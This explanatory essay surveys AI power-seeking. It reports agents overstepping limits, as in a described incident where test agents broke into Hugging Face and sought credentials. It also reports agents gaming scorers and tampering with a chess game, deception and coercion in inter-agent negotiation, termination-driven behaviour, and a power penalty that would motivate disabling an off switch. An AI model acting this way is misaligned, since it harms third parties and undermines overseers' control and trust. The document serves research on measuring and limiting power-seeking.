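The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

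The AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI system's influence therefore depends partly on how much it can write and how quickly. A developer could limit that influence by shortening the system's messages, without changing its goals.

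In all these conversations, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The results show that such a system could greatly influence people's opinions, but not whether it would try to do so without being instructed. A campaign that deploys a persuasive AI gains power even if the AI has no goal of its own to influence anyone.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests between AI agents. In one, two agents arranged a meeting for their users, who preferred different times. When the first agent was told to negotiate fairly, it got its user's preferred time in 2.7% of runs. The researchers then told it to use persuasion, deception or coercion.

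| First agent's instructions | Got the preferred time | No meeting arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

All three methods changed the other agent's choices, but only deception brought a clear overall gain. Persuasion and coercion often ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users than a compromise. This happened most often when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the first agent turned down. The number of failures under coercion may be somewhat overstated, because those negotiations had at most eight turns instead of twelve.

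In another test, two AI agents acting as researchers worked on a technical problem and shared a forum. One had a hidden instruction to steer the other towards an unproductive line of work. As a result, the share of runs in which the other agent substantially changed direction rose by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second agent had no conflicting interest and had every reason to think that its colleague was trying to help. In three other settings, the target was an overseer that could approve or reject a request, and all three kinds of influence also worked on average.

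Even with explicit instructions, some models were unwilling to use certain methods. When told to coerce, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4 of 2,240. Comparing instructed with uninstructed agents therefore doesn't separate ability from willingness, since a model that rarely makes threats may be unable to make them well or may be able but refuse. Smith and colleagues also ran a separate analysis of only the runs in which an agent made an attempt, but the models that attempt coercion may differ from those that refuse.

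### The Hugging Face incident

A real incident in July 2026 provides evidence of what agents do without such instructions. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined these agents' actions and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

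OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Their instructions allowed only one specified way to complete the task, and they recognised that the attack was not allowed.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to cheat on the test. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would examine how they reached their answers, and hoped to find out how the scorer worked. METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all of them expressed interest in the scorer, and about two thirds also wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials. Only about a fifth mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. Other AI agents did this classification,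 and METR did not have time to check it closely. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of its motives.

This looks like a case of instrumental convergence. The agents acquired other people's credentials and computing resources because these seemed useful for passing a test that had nothing to do with controlling Hugging Face. Azarm and colleagues describe a similar earlier experiment, in which Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked language models to beat a chess program. Some models that were losing tampered with the game, though nobody had suggested cheating.

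The incident also shows why low rates of power-seeking in tests like SysAdmin aren't very reassuring. The 1,200 agents that found the message channel were a small fraction of those launched. But of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. An agent alone might never have found a way into Hugging Face, but once one had succeeded and shared its method, the others could follow it. SysAdmin can't detect this kind of spread because it gives each model a few short tasks to do alone. It also tested older models than the ones in the incident.

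Agents in the incident influenced one another without any human telling them to. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message channel while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents persuaded others to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin their own chances of passing.

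One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off because it still had budget left. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already spoiled its own attempt and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it then gave in, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. This is power in Dahl's sense, since the message seems to have changed what the agent would otherwise have done.

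A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they gave and followed orders so readily, even if they did not want to control one another. If so, they may have treated the coordinator's messages much like a user's instructions.

### Wanting power for itself

To find out whether an agent wants power for its own sake, we have to see what it does when power stops being useful, for example when the gatekeeper's toll is abolished. Few of these experiments include such a change. Harris and Suo's calculations don't test this, because they measure how useful a position is for random goals. The persuasion experiments don't test it either, because they gave the AI a reason to seek influence.

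In SysAdmin, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and did this much more when a pass rate below 70% would lead to its termination. It gave the threat as its reason. This suggests that the threat influenced its behavior, rather than thoroughness alone, but it doesn't show why the model wanted to avoid termination. A model that wanted to survive in order to finish its work would behave the same way as one that valued survival for its own sake.

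In the Hugging Face incident, the coordinating agent had hoped that the company's systems would give it a way to tamper with the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents reported finding no connection. An agent that valued control over Hugging Face for its own sake would have had a reason to continue. However, the record of this agent ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

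It is also hard to explain why some agents gave up their own runs if they were seeking power or survival for themselves. They might still have valued the group's power, but the group mostly used it to try to fool the scorer.

A more direct test would offer an agent extra access after its last task, when it has no further use for it, and require it to give up something small in return. An agent that declined probably wanted such access only as a means to other goals. An agent that accepted might value access for its own sake, or it might be acting out of habit because extra access usually helped during training. To tell these apart, researchers could vary how much the agent has to give up and see when it declines.

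## Splitting a utility function into reward components

If an agent will give something up for power it can't use, the amount it gives up is a measure of its taste for power. One way to include this taste in a utility function is to write the function as a weighted sum of reward components:

U = w₁ × own task + w₂ × others' welfare + w₃ × fairness + w₄ × others' approval + w₅ × influence over others

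A designer could try to set w₅, and an observer could try to estimate it from the agent's choices. An agent with w₅ = 0 might still seek power to serve the other four components, but would not want power for its own sake.

The closest direct statement of this idea comes from an economics paper about people, *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025). It models a person's utility as the sum of five terms: how money is divided between the person and a partner, the ability to help the partner, the ability to hurt the partner, the person's knowledge that they have this power, and the partner's knowledge of it.

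The nearest proposals for AI are mostly forum posts, and each covers only some of the components. One post, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that under certain assumptions a selfish AI and an altruistic one would differ only in whether their utility functions reward their own empowerment or other people's. One objection is that people want enjoyment and freedom from suffering as well as options, so an AI that maximised their empowerment would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

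The 2021 paper *Be Considerate* gives an agent a separate "caring coefficient" for each other agent. The agent knows only which goals each of the others might have and how probable each goal is. When it finishes its task, it receives a reward for the returns the others can still expect, weighted by these coefficients. A fairness version bases the reward on the worst-off agent instead. For example, leaving two people with expected returns of 10 and 2 gives a higher total than leaving them with 6 and 5, but the fairness version gives a larger reward for 6 and 5.

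A weighted sum also restricts the compromises an agent can make. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), where the first number is for the agent's task and the second is for other people's welfare. If the two weights add up to 1, one of the extreme plans is always worth at least 5 and the compromise is worth 4, so no weights select the compromise. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey, describes systems that keep the components separate and let each agent value them with its own utility function, which need not be a weighted sum. A group decision can then take everyone's utilities into account, but it needs rules that stop agents from misreporting them.

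### A gatekeeper with weights

Suppose the gatekeeper now earns a toll of 1 whenever the gate is open. The traveller can see the gate and gets 10 if it is open and 6 if it is shut. The gatekeeper puts a weight of a on the traveller's payoff and a weight of b on any loss it causes the traveller, which is 4 if it shuts the gate. Its utilities are

Open: 1 + 10a

Shut: 6a + 4b

The gatekeeper shuts the gate when b is greater than a + 0.25. If it doesn't care about the traveller, it gives up the toll whenever b is above 0.25.

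Now suppose the owner of the right-hand road pays the gatekeeper 3 to shut the gate. Shutting it is then worth 3 + 6a + 4b, so the gatekeeper shuts it when b is greater than a − 0.5.

| Gatekeeper | a | b | No payment | Rival pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | 0 | 0 | Opens | Shuts |
| Likes power | 0 | 0.5 | Shuts | Shuts |
| Cares about the traveller | 1 | 0 | Opens | Opens |

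Both gatekeepers keep the gate shut while the rival is paying, so we can't tell which one likes power and which only wants money. When the payments stop, only the one who likes power keeps it shut.

We can also find the difference between a and b by varying the toll, but not their individual values. If there is no rival and the gatekeeper starts opening the gate once the toll exceeds 2, then 4(b − a) must be 2, so b is 0.5 higher than a. A spiteful gatekeeper, with a at −0.5 and b at 0, would make the same choices as the one who likes power. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019) similarly argues that people who enjoy power may look spiteful if they can use it only to reduce another person's pay.

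To distinguish power from spite, we could wait until a tree falls across the left road, leaving the traveller with 6, and offer the gatekeeper 1 to clear it. The spiteful gatekeeper would refuse, because the traveller's gain of 4 would lower its own utility by 2. The gatekeeper that likes power would accept, because it did not cause the traveller's loss. This test works only if leaving the tree there doesn't count as causing a loss.

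A concern for fairness can also make the gatekeeper shut the gate. Suppose it has no taste for power or spite, but loses c units of utility for every unit the traveller is ahead. With the gate open, the traveller is ahead by 9, so the gatekeeper's utility is 1 − 9c. With the gate shut, the traveller is ahead by 6, so the gatekeeper's utility is −6c. The gatekeeper therefore shuts the gate if c is above 1/3.

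### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward of 0 in every situation fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

In 1999, Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada had described another source of ambiguity, called potential-based shaping. We can give each state a number Φ, its potential, and add

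γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step, where γ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted rewards, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, the return of every policy changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

For example, suppose the state "gate shut" has a potential of 5, all other states have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The gatekeeper then gets a bonus of 5 for shutting the gate and loses 5 at the next step, when the traveller sets off and the game ends. The bonus therefore has no effect on what the gatekeeper should do, even though it looks like a strong taste for power.

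This kind of ambiguity is harmless, because the same behaviour is optimal under both reward functions even if we change how actions lead from one state to another. The ambiguity created by the rival's payments matters more, because the two gatekeepers behave differently once the payments stop. An observer therefore needs to know how the agent would behave where the likely explanations disagree, but doesn't need the exact reward function.

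We can find out by creating those situations, as we did by stopping the payments, or by asking whoever designed the agent. Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what they wanted. Because that function may be wrong, the method tries to infer the reward they intended. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), this lets a system assess when the reward it was given is reliable. The active version asks the designer to compare possible reward functions, choosing the comparisons it expects to be most informative. This can clarify what a designer wants a gatekeeper to do, but it doesn't show what a gatekeeper pursues after training.

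All these methods also need an assumption about how competent the agent is. For example, a gatekeeper that leaves the gate shut may like power, or it may not have worked out how to open the gate.

### Paying for power with no other use

Economists have run experiments on people that resemble stopping the rival's payments. In Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment, a player could accept $12.30 each for themselves and a partner, or choose the partner's earnings, anywhere from $0 to $16.30, usually for a fee of up to $2. Later, the player chose between two fixed options, the equal split and the result they had paid for. A player who had paid because they wanted that result should choose it again, while one who had paid for the power to choose should now take the equal split.

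Pikulina and Tergiman found that about 28% of people valued power without caring about their partner's payoff, about 8% valued both power and the partner's payoff, and about 47% valued neither. The people who valued only power gave their partners amounts across almost the whole range, while 94% of those who cared about payoffs always gave the maximum.

The people who paid for power apparently wanted to decide another person's outcome themselves, not just to have more options. When the recipient was a charity instead of a person, hardly anyone paid for power alone, though the range of options was the same. Hardly anyone paid for it either when a computer would then pick the partner's earnings at random.

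Gidseg let people choose how much power to buy. In one round, a buyer who spent $1 could raise or lower the partner's earnings by up to $2. A buyer who only wanted to give the partner an extra $1 needed to spend 50 cents, so spending more suggests they valued the unused options. In another game, people could buy the same power over points that had no effect on anyone's earnings.

Many people bought more power than they used, and many bought as much power over worthless points as over money. It made no difference whether the partner would learn what the buyer had done, or how certain the buyer was of being the one in control. Gidseg therefore attributes the value of power to the range of options itself, not to recognition.

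| Type | Share of people | What they did with power over money |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised the partner's earnings in some rounds and lowered them in others |
| Benevolent | 28% | Raised them at least once, never lowered them |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or not at all |
| Malevolent | 10% | Lowered them at least once, never raised them |

How people used power was a poor guide to why they wanted it. The benevolent group chose the highest earnings for their partners, but they were willing to buy as much power over points as over money. The malevolent group cared more about the consequences. Its members who had played for money first bought much less power over points. An observer who saw only the benevolent group's gifts would have overestimated how much its members valued others' welfare and underestimated how much they valued influence.

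These experiments involved no more than about $2 of a person's own money at a time, so they don't show what anyone would give up for real authority. People may also have bought power over points because it made the laboratory session more interesting. But each game removes one reason for wanting power and leaves the others in place, so the method can separate components that are mixed together in ordinary behaviour.

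### Components used in training

The designer of an AI system can write the components directly into its reward function. One component researchers have tried is inequity aversion, a dislike of earning more or less than others. Edward Hughes and colleagues introduced it for reinforcement learning agents in 2018, and their inequity-averse agents outscored ordinary ones in Cleanup and Harvest.

Social value orientation, an idea from psychology, describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. It is an angle, with 0° for someone who cares only about their own reward, 45° for someone who wants equal shares and 90° for someone who cares only about others. In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents a target angle and penalised them for missing it. Agents trained in groups with a mix of angles learned policies that worked better, and in a wider range of situations,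 than those of agents from groups with a single angle.

In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) reward an agent for its effect on its teammates' value estimates. Each teammate predicts its future return. The program compares this prediction with a target, which is the teammate's next reward plus its predicted return from the following state. The influencing agent learns to reduce the difference, which is meant to help its teammates reach their goals faster.

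In one test, two agents had to get into the same room by operating switches that opened doors. Fayad and Ibrahim's agents succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25% for agents that used the causal influence reward. But Fayad and Ibrahim's method also rewarded the team for trying unfamiliar actions, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the influence component.

The gap between prediction and target can be small even when a teammate is doing badly. If the gate is always shut, the traveller correctly predicts a payoff of 6 and the gap is 0. A gatekeeper who opened the gate unpredictably would give the traveller a higher average payoff but a larger gap. Fayad and Ibrahim's agents also had ordinary rewards for completing the task, which gave them a reason to avoid such results.

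A designer may include a reward component without valuing what it measures. Liu et al., in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, distinguish the reward that guides an agent's learning from the reward that people use to judge the result. An agent with limited knowledge or computing power can score higher on the second reward if it learns from a different one. An influence component in the guiding reward might therefore be there only to help a team learn to cooperate. Similarly, a power penalty gives influence a negative weight in the guiding reward.

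We can also split a reward into one component per person. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the robot has no task of its own. The designer first chooses a measure of each person's power, then a rule for combining these measures into a reward. The rule can favour people with little power. This separates the definition of power from the choice of who should have it.

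Choosing components and weights by hand is difficult even for familiar tasks. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Approval or fairness would be harder to measure than most of what matters in driving.

### Rewards modelled on human social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, looks for better components in human psychology. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that a reward function is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous effect on what the program learns. If we reward a game-playing program for losing instead of winning, it will become very good at losing. Yet most research is about how to maximise a reward, and little is about what the reward should be.

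Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. The program can apply the penalty only when it detects a lie, so it penalizes getting caught. An AI might therefore learn to lie more carefully. The same problem would affect a penalty for seeking influence.

People sometimes behave honestly when nobody is watching. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, attributes much of this to an "Approval Reward" in the brain. This reward makes us feel good when people we like or admire are pleased with us, and also when we imagine they would be. Someone saving up for a car, for instance, can feel proud of the plan months before they buy the car. Byrnes thinks this kind of reward depends on what a person is thinking, whereas AI researchers nearly always reward only outward behaviour.

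Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes four social rewards and asks which ones an AI should have.

| Reward | What feels good | Include it in an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend is happy | Yes |
| Approval | A friend is pleased with me | Yes |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy is suffering | No |
| Provocation | An enemy is upset with me | No |

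This list has no component for influence or dominance. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, distinguish dominance, which people gain through aggression and threats, from prestige, which they gain by being competent or useful. A wish for approval leads most directly to prestige. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes describes dominance and prestige as built on a more basic process, in which two people who want different things settle who will mostly lead and who will mostly follow. If that is right, we can't remove dominance from an AI just by deleting a "dominance" component.

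Leaving the desire for influence out of an AI's utility function would not prevent it from seeking enormous power either. Byrnes expects that a very powerful AI with only a sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because it would want them to feel as much pleasure as possible. An AI that only wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it.

Byrnes hopes that approval can also produce motives that restrain such plans, such as pride in being honest and respect for what other people want. But these motives might depend on a risk of getting caught. Take the gatekeeper with a at 0 and b at 0.5, who gains 2 from the traveller's loss but gives up a toll of 1 by shutting the gate. Suppose it also loses 4 if the traveller disapproves. If the traveller is certain to find out who shut the gate, the gatekeeper leaves it open. If the chance is only 10%, the expected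 penalty is 0.4, which is less than the net gain of 1, so the gatekeeper shuts it. A proud gatekeeper who instead lost 4 by thinking of itself as a bully would leave the gate open even if nobody could find out.

After arguing both sides, Byrnes concludes that motives like pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the AI develops them in the right way. An AI might learn to value whatever its chosen role models value, but Byrnes worries that this would teach it to seem honest, which is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake, such as understanding things. It might then admire people who explain things clearly and take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes admits that this plan seems convoluted and its details are uncertain.

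Choosing the weights is a further problem. A very strong sympathy reward would overwhelm the other motives and a very weak one would do nothing, so Byrnes argues that some range in between must have an important effect without overwhelming them. This doesn't show that any setting in that range is safe, and Byrnes doesn't know which setting is right. Byrnes has also warned that a reward function with a hundred adjustable numbers doesn't help if every setting is dangerous. Testing might not find a safe setting, because an AI could behave well in tests and then, once deployed, extend its sympathy to the wrong things, such as teddy bears or other AIs.

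Byrnes's argument concerns a hypothetical future AI that learns by reinforcement, as he thinks the brain does. Today's language models learn largely by imitating people, and Byrnes says they show some signs of approval-seeking for that reason. Researchers disagree about whether this tendency will last as models become more capable. For the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind, programmers would have to write an approval reward themselves, and nobody yet knows how.

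### From rewards to goals

Even a well-designed reward function might not give an AI the goals it describes. In the note that now opens Stavrianos's post, Turner compares a reward to a learning rate, the setting that controls how much each example changes a neural network. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the program tries an action and then becomes more likely to repeat it, in proportion to the reward. The reward determines how the network changes, but the network doesn't have to represent the reward or pursue more of it.

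For example, suppose a designer sets a at 0 and b at 1, so shutting the gate earns 4 and opening it earns 1. If the gatekeeper opens the gate every time from the start, it always gets 1, and training reinforces opening. Because it never tries shutting the gate, the large weight on power never affects its behavior.

The opposite can happen too. A gatekeeper trained with both weights at 0 while the rival was paying would learn to shut the gate. If the payments stopped after training, it might keep shutting the gate out of habit. Our test would then suggest a taste for power that was never in the reward function. To tell habit from taste, we could put the gatekeeper in a situation where it would have to do something new to keep control.

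Byrnes and Turner disagree less than it may seem, because both distinguish an AI's reward function from its motives. Human behavior supports this distinction. Many people avoid addictive drugs that would be highly rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Byrnes still considers the reward function by far the most important thing designers can control in a brain-like AI. That could be true even if the AI's goals differ from the reward, as long as designers can predict how they differ.

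Some recent evidence supports Turner. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also began to misbehave in other ways, including by attempting sabotage. When the researchers told the models during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The effect of rewarding cheating on the models' character thus depended on how the instructions presented it.

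In the Hugging Face incident, the agents took an interest in the automatic scorer, as we would expect if training had made them care about their scores. But some agreed to sacrifice their runs for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. Training may have rewarded cooperation, and the habit may have lasted when it no longer helped them.

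## Training agents with a term for power

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2020, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to reach goals other than its task. The designer picks some extra goals, which can be random. At each step, the program estimates how well the agent could do at each extra goal after taking the action it is considering and after doing nothing. The program averages the sizes of these differences, multiplies the average by a weight, and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

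Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a letter to the town hall, or 11 if it borrows the mayor's master key and takes a short cut. Holding the key would raise its average prospects on the extra goals from 3 to 8. With a weight of 0.3 on that change of 5, the penalty is 1.5. The short cut is then worth 9.5, less than the 10 for the ordinary route, so the robot leaves the key alone. The penalty also applies when an action lowers the robot's prospects, which discourages it from breaking things.

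Heitzig and Potham point out that this method measures only the agent's own options, not what people can do. A gatekeeper who has the key can reopen the gate at the next step, so shutting it hardly changes the gatekeeper's prospects. The penalty is close to 0, even though the traveller can no longer take the left road.

### A penalty on others' power

Li and Dennis train each agent to limit the power that other agents have over it. Agent i maximises

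Uᵢ = task utility − λ × (others' adversarial power over i, added up over all steps)

where λ is a weight and adversarial power is how much another agent could cost i by acting against it for one step.

In the Attack-Defense game, the risky option X is worth 3 − 3λ and the safe option Y is worth 2, so the agent switches from X to Y once λ is above 1/3. In the larger version of the game, the agent buys more protection as λ rises.

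| Weight λ | Best option | Task utility | Other player's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | A | 3 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | B | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.67 | C | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.67 to 1 | D | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 1 | E | 1 | 0 |

With more than two agents, the penalty averages the other agents' powers, which can hide a single point of failure. In one of Li and Dennis's test games, a player divides five coins between several bins. A coin in a bin shared with one partner is worth 2 to the player, but the partner can destroy it. Partners normally accept the coins 90% of the time, so five coins in one partner's bin are worth 9 on average, and that partner could destroy them all. If the player spreads the coins over two partners' bins, they are still worth 9 on average, but neither partner could destroy them all. The average power of the three other players is 3 in both cases, so the penalty gives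 the player no reason to spread the coins.

The penalty has to apply in every state, including those that occur only after someone misbehaves, because the calculation of power allows for only one hostile step and assumes everyone is trustworthy afterwards. Suppose the penalty applied only at the start, and sabotage at the first step led to the Attack-Defense game. If the agent plans to play X after the sabotage, it expects to end up with 3 instead of 2, so the saboteur seems to have less power over it. The agent would therefore plan to play X and expose itself to the saboteur again. Li and Dennis give the example of a team whose members work separately to avoid depending on each other. As soon as one of them failed, the others would form an assembly line that any member could stop.

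Li and Dennis therefore make the agent weigh task utility against power again in each state. With λ = 1/2, X is worth 1.5 after the sabotage and Y is worth 2, so the agent protects itself.

Nash's theorem does not directly guarantee that a group of such agents has an equilibrium. The theorem covers finite games with a fixed payoff for each combination of actions, but here the penalty depends on the agents' whole policies. Li and Dennis address this by constructing another game, the attack game, with ordinary payoffs. In it, an attack occurs with probability λ. If there is an attack, chance picks a victim, a step and one of the other players, and an adversary controls that player for that step.

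For example, an agent that plays X in the Attack-Defense game gets 0 if there is an attack, which happens with probability λ, and 3 otherwise. Its average is 3 − 3λ, the same as its utility with the penalty, so a penalty on power works like a chance of attack. Nash's theorem applies to the attack game, so we can work backwards from the last step to find policies that no agent would want to change at any single state. These policies are also an equilibrium for agents with the penalty.

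The match is exact when the game has one step. In a game with T steps, applying the λ penalty at every step corresponds to a single attack with probability λT, which makes sense only if λT is at most 1. Li and Dennis's proof does not address this limit, and their cooking experiments use much larger values. An equilibrium may still exist when λT exceeds 1, but this argument does not establish it.

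### Adding attacks or adding a penalty

The simpler of Li and Dennis's two algorithms adds attacks to the training data. Before each game, the program picks one agent to learn and another as the possible attacker. At every step, with probability λ, an adversary replaces the attacker's normal action with one that hurts the learner. A separate neural network learns which actions do the most harm. If λ is small, the learner sees few attacks, so its training is noisy.

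The other algorithm adds a penalty at every step:

1. It simulates the partner's normal action and adds the learner's reward to the return it can expect from the next state.
2. It goes back to the same state and does the same for the adversary's action.
3. It subtracts the second total from the first to get the partner's power, and takes λ times this from the learner's reward.

This algorithm considers an attack at every step and scales it down by λ, so it doesn't rely on rare attacks occurring. Both algorithms predict returns with a neural network instead of playing each game to the end. They also start training games from random states, so that agents learn to recover from sabotage they would otherwise rarely see.

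Li and Dennis tested both algorithms in a two-player cooking game based on the video game Overcooked. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The agents share a nearby pot, and each has a private pot farther away. In 105 steps, they can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other uses its private pot. They can make eight if both use their private pots, and seven if they form an assembly line at the shared pot. The nine-soup plan earns the most, but the agent using its private pot passes the shared one and could drop in the wrong ingredient.

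The table gives averages over five trials with λ at 0.25.

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Adding attacks | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Adding a penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

The power figures can exceed the task reward because they add up the damage a partner could do at each step, even though the partner could not do all of it in one game. The penalty reduced the agents' task reward by about 10% and the power over each of them by about 60%. This trade improves the agents' own objective for any λ above about 0.08. Neither algorithm was clearly better. Adding a penalty did better for agent 0, but the results of adding attacks varied a lot between trials, and the difference for agent 1 was small.

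Li and Dennis also tried replacing the learned adversary with a search through every action for the most harmful one. This made little difference in a game with only six actions. Predicting returns mattered far more, because without it the agents earned nothing in the time available.

In another version of the game, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Li and Dennis set λ at 0.0001.

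| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Adding attacks | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Adding a penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

At this weight, only about 1% of games contain an attack, and agents that trained with attacks kept using the shared pot. In three further trials, the adversary tried to put something in the pot at every opportunity from the start of training. Agents trained this way avoided the danger but earned only 65.5, while agents with the penalty avoided it with the same 10% loss as before. These results are the best evidence for the penalty, because rare disasters are hard to learn about from examples. However, the method needs a simulator in which the disaster can happen, and outside a game the designers may not know what to simulate.

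### Whose power over whom?

Li and Dennis's method penalizes each agent for the power other agents have over it. An AI system with this penalty would try to limit what people could do to it. If switching the system off would reduce its return by 10 units, its off switch gives people a power of 10 over it, and the penalty gives it a reason to disable the switch.

Limiting an AI's power over people requires a different term, and reversing the penalty so that it applies to the AI's own power does not work. Suppose the gatekeeper earns a toll of 1 when the gate is open and loses λ for each unit of its own adversarial power over the traveller. If it normally opens the gate, shutting it would reduce the traveller's utility by 4, so the gatekeeper's power is 4 and its utility is 1 − 4λ. If it always shuts the gate, it can do no further harm, so its power and utility are both 0. With λ above 1/4,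 the gatekeeper therefore shuts the gate for good. To protect the traveller, the term has to reflect what the traveller can achieve as well as how much worse the gatekeeper could make things.

### Rewarding an AI for human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which Heitzig and Potham published in 2025, proposes rewarding an AI system, which they call a robot, for people's ability to reach their goals. The designer lists goals that each person might have. Each goal is an event, such as being in a certain place at a certain time. For each one, the robot estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is then

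W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V^ζ

The sum is over all the possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and the experiment uses 2.

X is roughly the number of goals the person can choose between. If the gate is always open, the traveller can reach either road, so X is 2 and their power is 1 bit. If the gate is always shut, X is 1 and their power is 0. If the gatekeeper tosses a coin, the traveller can take the left road only half the time, so X is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 and their power is about 0.32 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less. Someone who can try for any of four goals, with a 50% chance of success at each, has an X of 1, the same as someone with a single certain outcome.

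The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their habits, mistakes and expectations of each other. The robot assumes that people plan for the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham don't claim this assumption is realistic, but it gives the robot a reason to make commitments.

For example, suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person can press one of two buttons. If the robot does A whichever button is pressed, the person can reach only one goal, so X is 1. If it secretly assigns a task to each button, the person must guess and gets what they want half the time, so X is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a person who makes no mistakes always gets what they want, so X is 2. The robot therefore labels the buttons, and it does not need to guess which task the person wants.

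To combine several people's power at one moment, the robot's reward is

U = −(Σ X^−ξ)^η

where the sum is over people. The experiment sets ξ to 1, so each person adds 1/X to a total that the robot tries to keep small. The robot maximises the discounted sum of these rewards over time. Setting η slightly above 1 discourages it from letting people's power collapse at one time in order to raise it at another.

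This formula strongly favours people with few options. If two people have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes one option from the first person, that person alone adds 1, so the total is above 1 however many options the second person gains. The robot therefore has no reason to take the option.

This protection weakens when there are more people. With three people who have two options each, the total is 1.5. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option and gives the others five each, the total falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the robot would make the change. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove that gains to k other people, who start with one bit each, can never justify taking someone's last bit if ξ is at least log₂(k + 1). For a million other people, ξ would have to be about 20. The robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the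 least power.

The robot also maximises softly, meaning it usually, but not always, picks better actions. With the experiment's settings, it picks an action twice as bad as another 1/32 as often. This is meant to limit the damage if the measure leaves out something important, but the robot could also do something disastrous by mistake. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, it has a small chance of flipping a switch that destroys the world.

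Training has two phases. In the first, the robot learns in a simulator how a person would pursue each possible goal. In the second, it holds this model fixed while it learns its own policy and estimates people's power. The second phase may not converge, because the robot's policy and people's prospects depend on each other.

Heitzig and Potham tested the algorithm on a small grid, where a locked door stood between one simulated person and their goal. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It worked out these steps without a reward for any of them. But this was an easy test, because opening the door helped with many goals at once and there was no other person whose power the robot could reduce.

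### What such a robot would do

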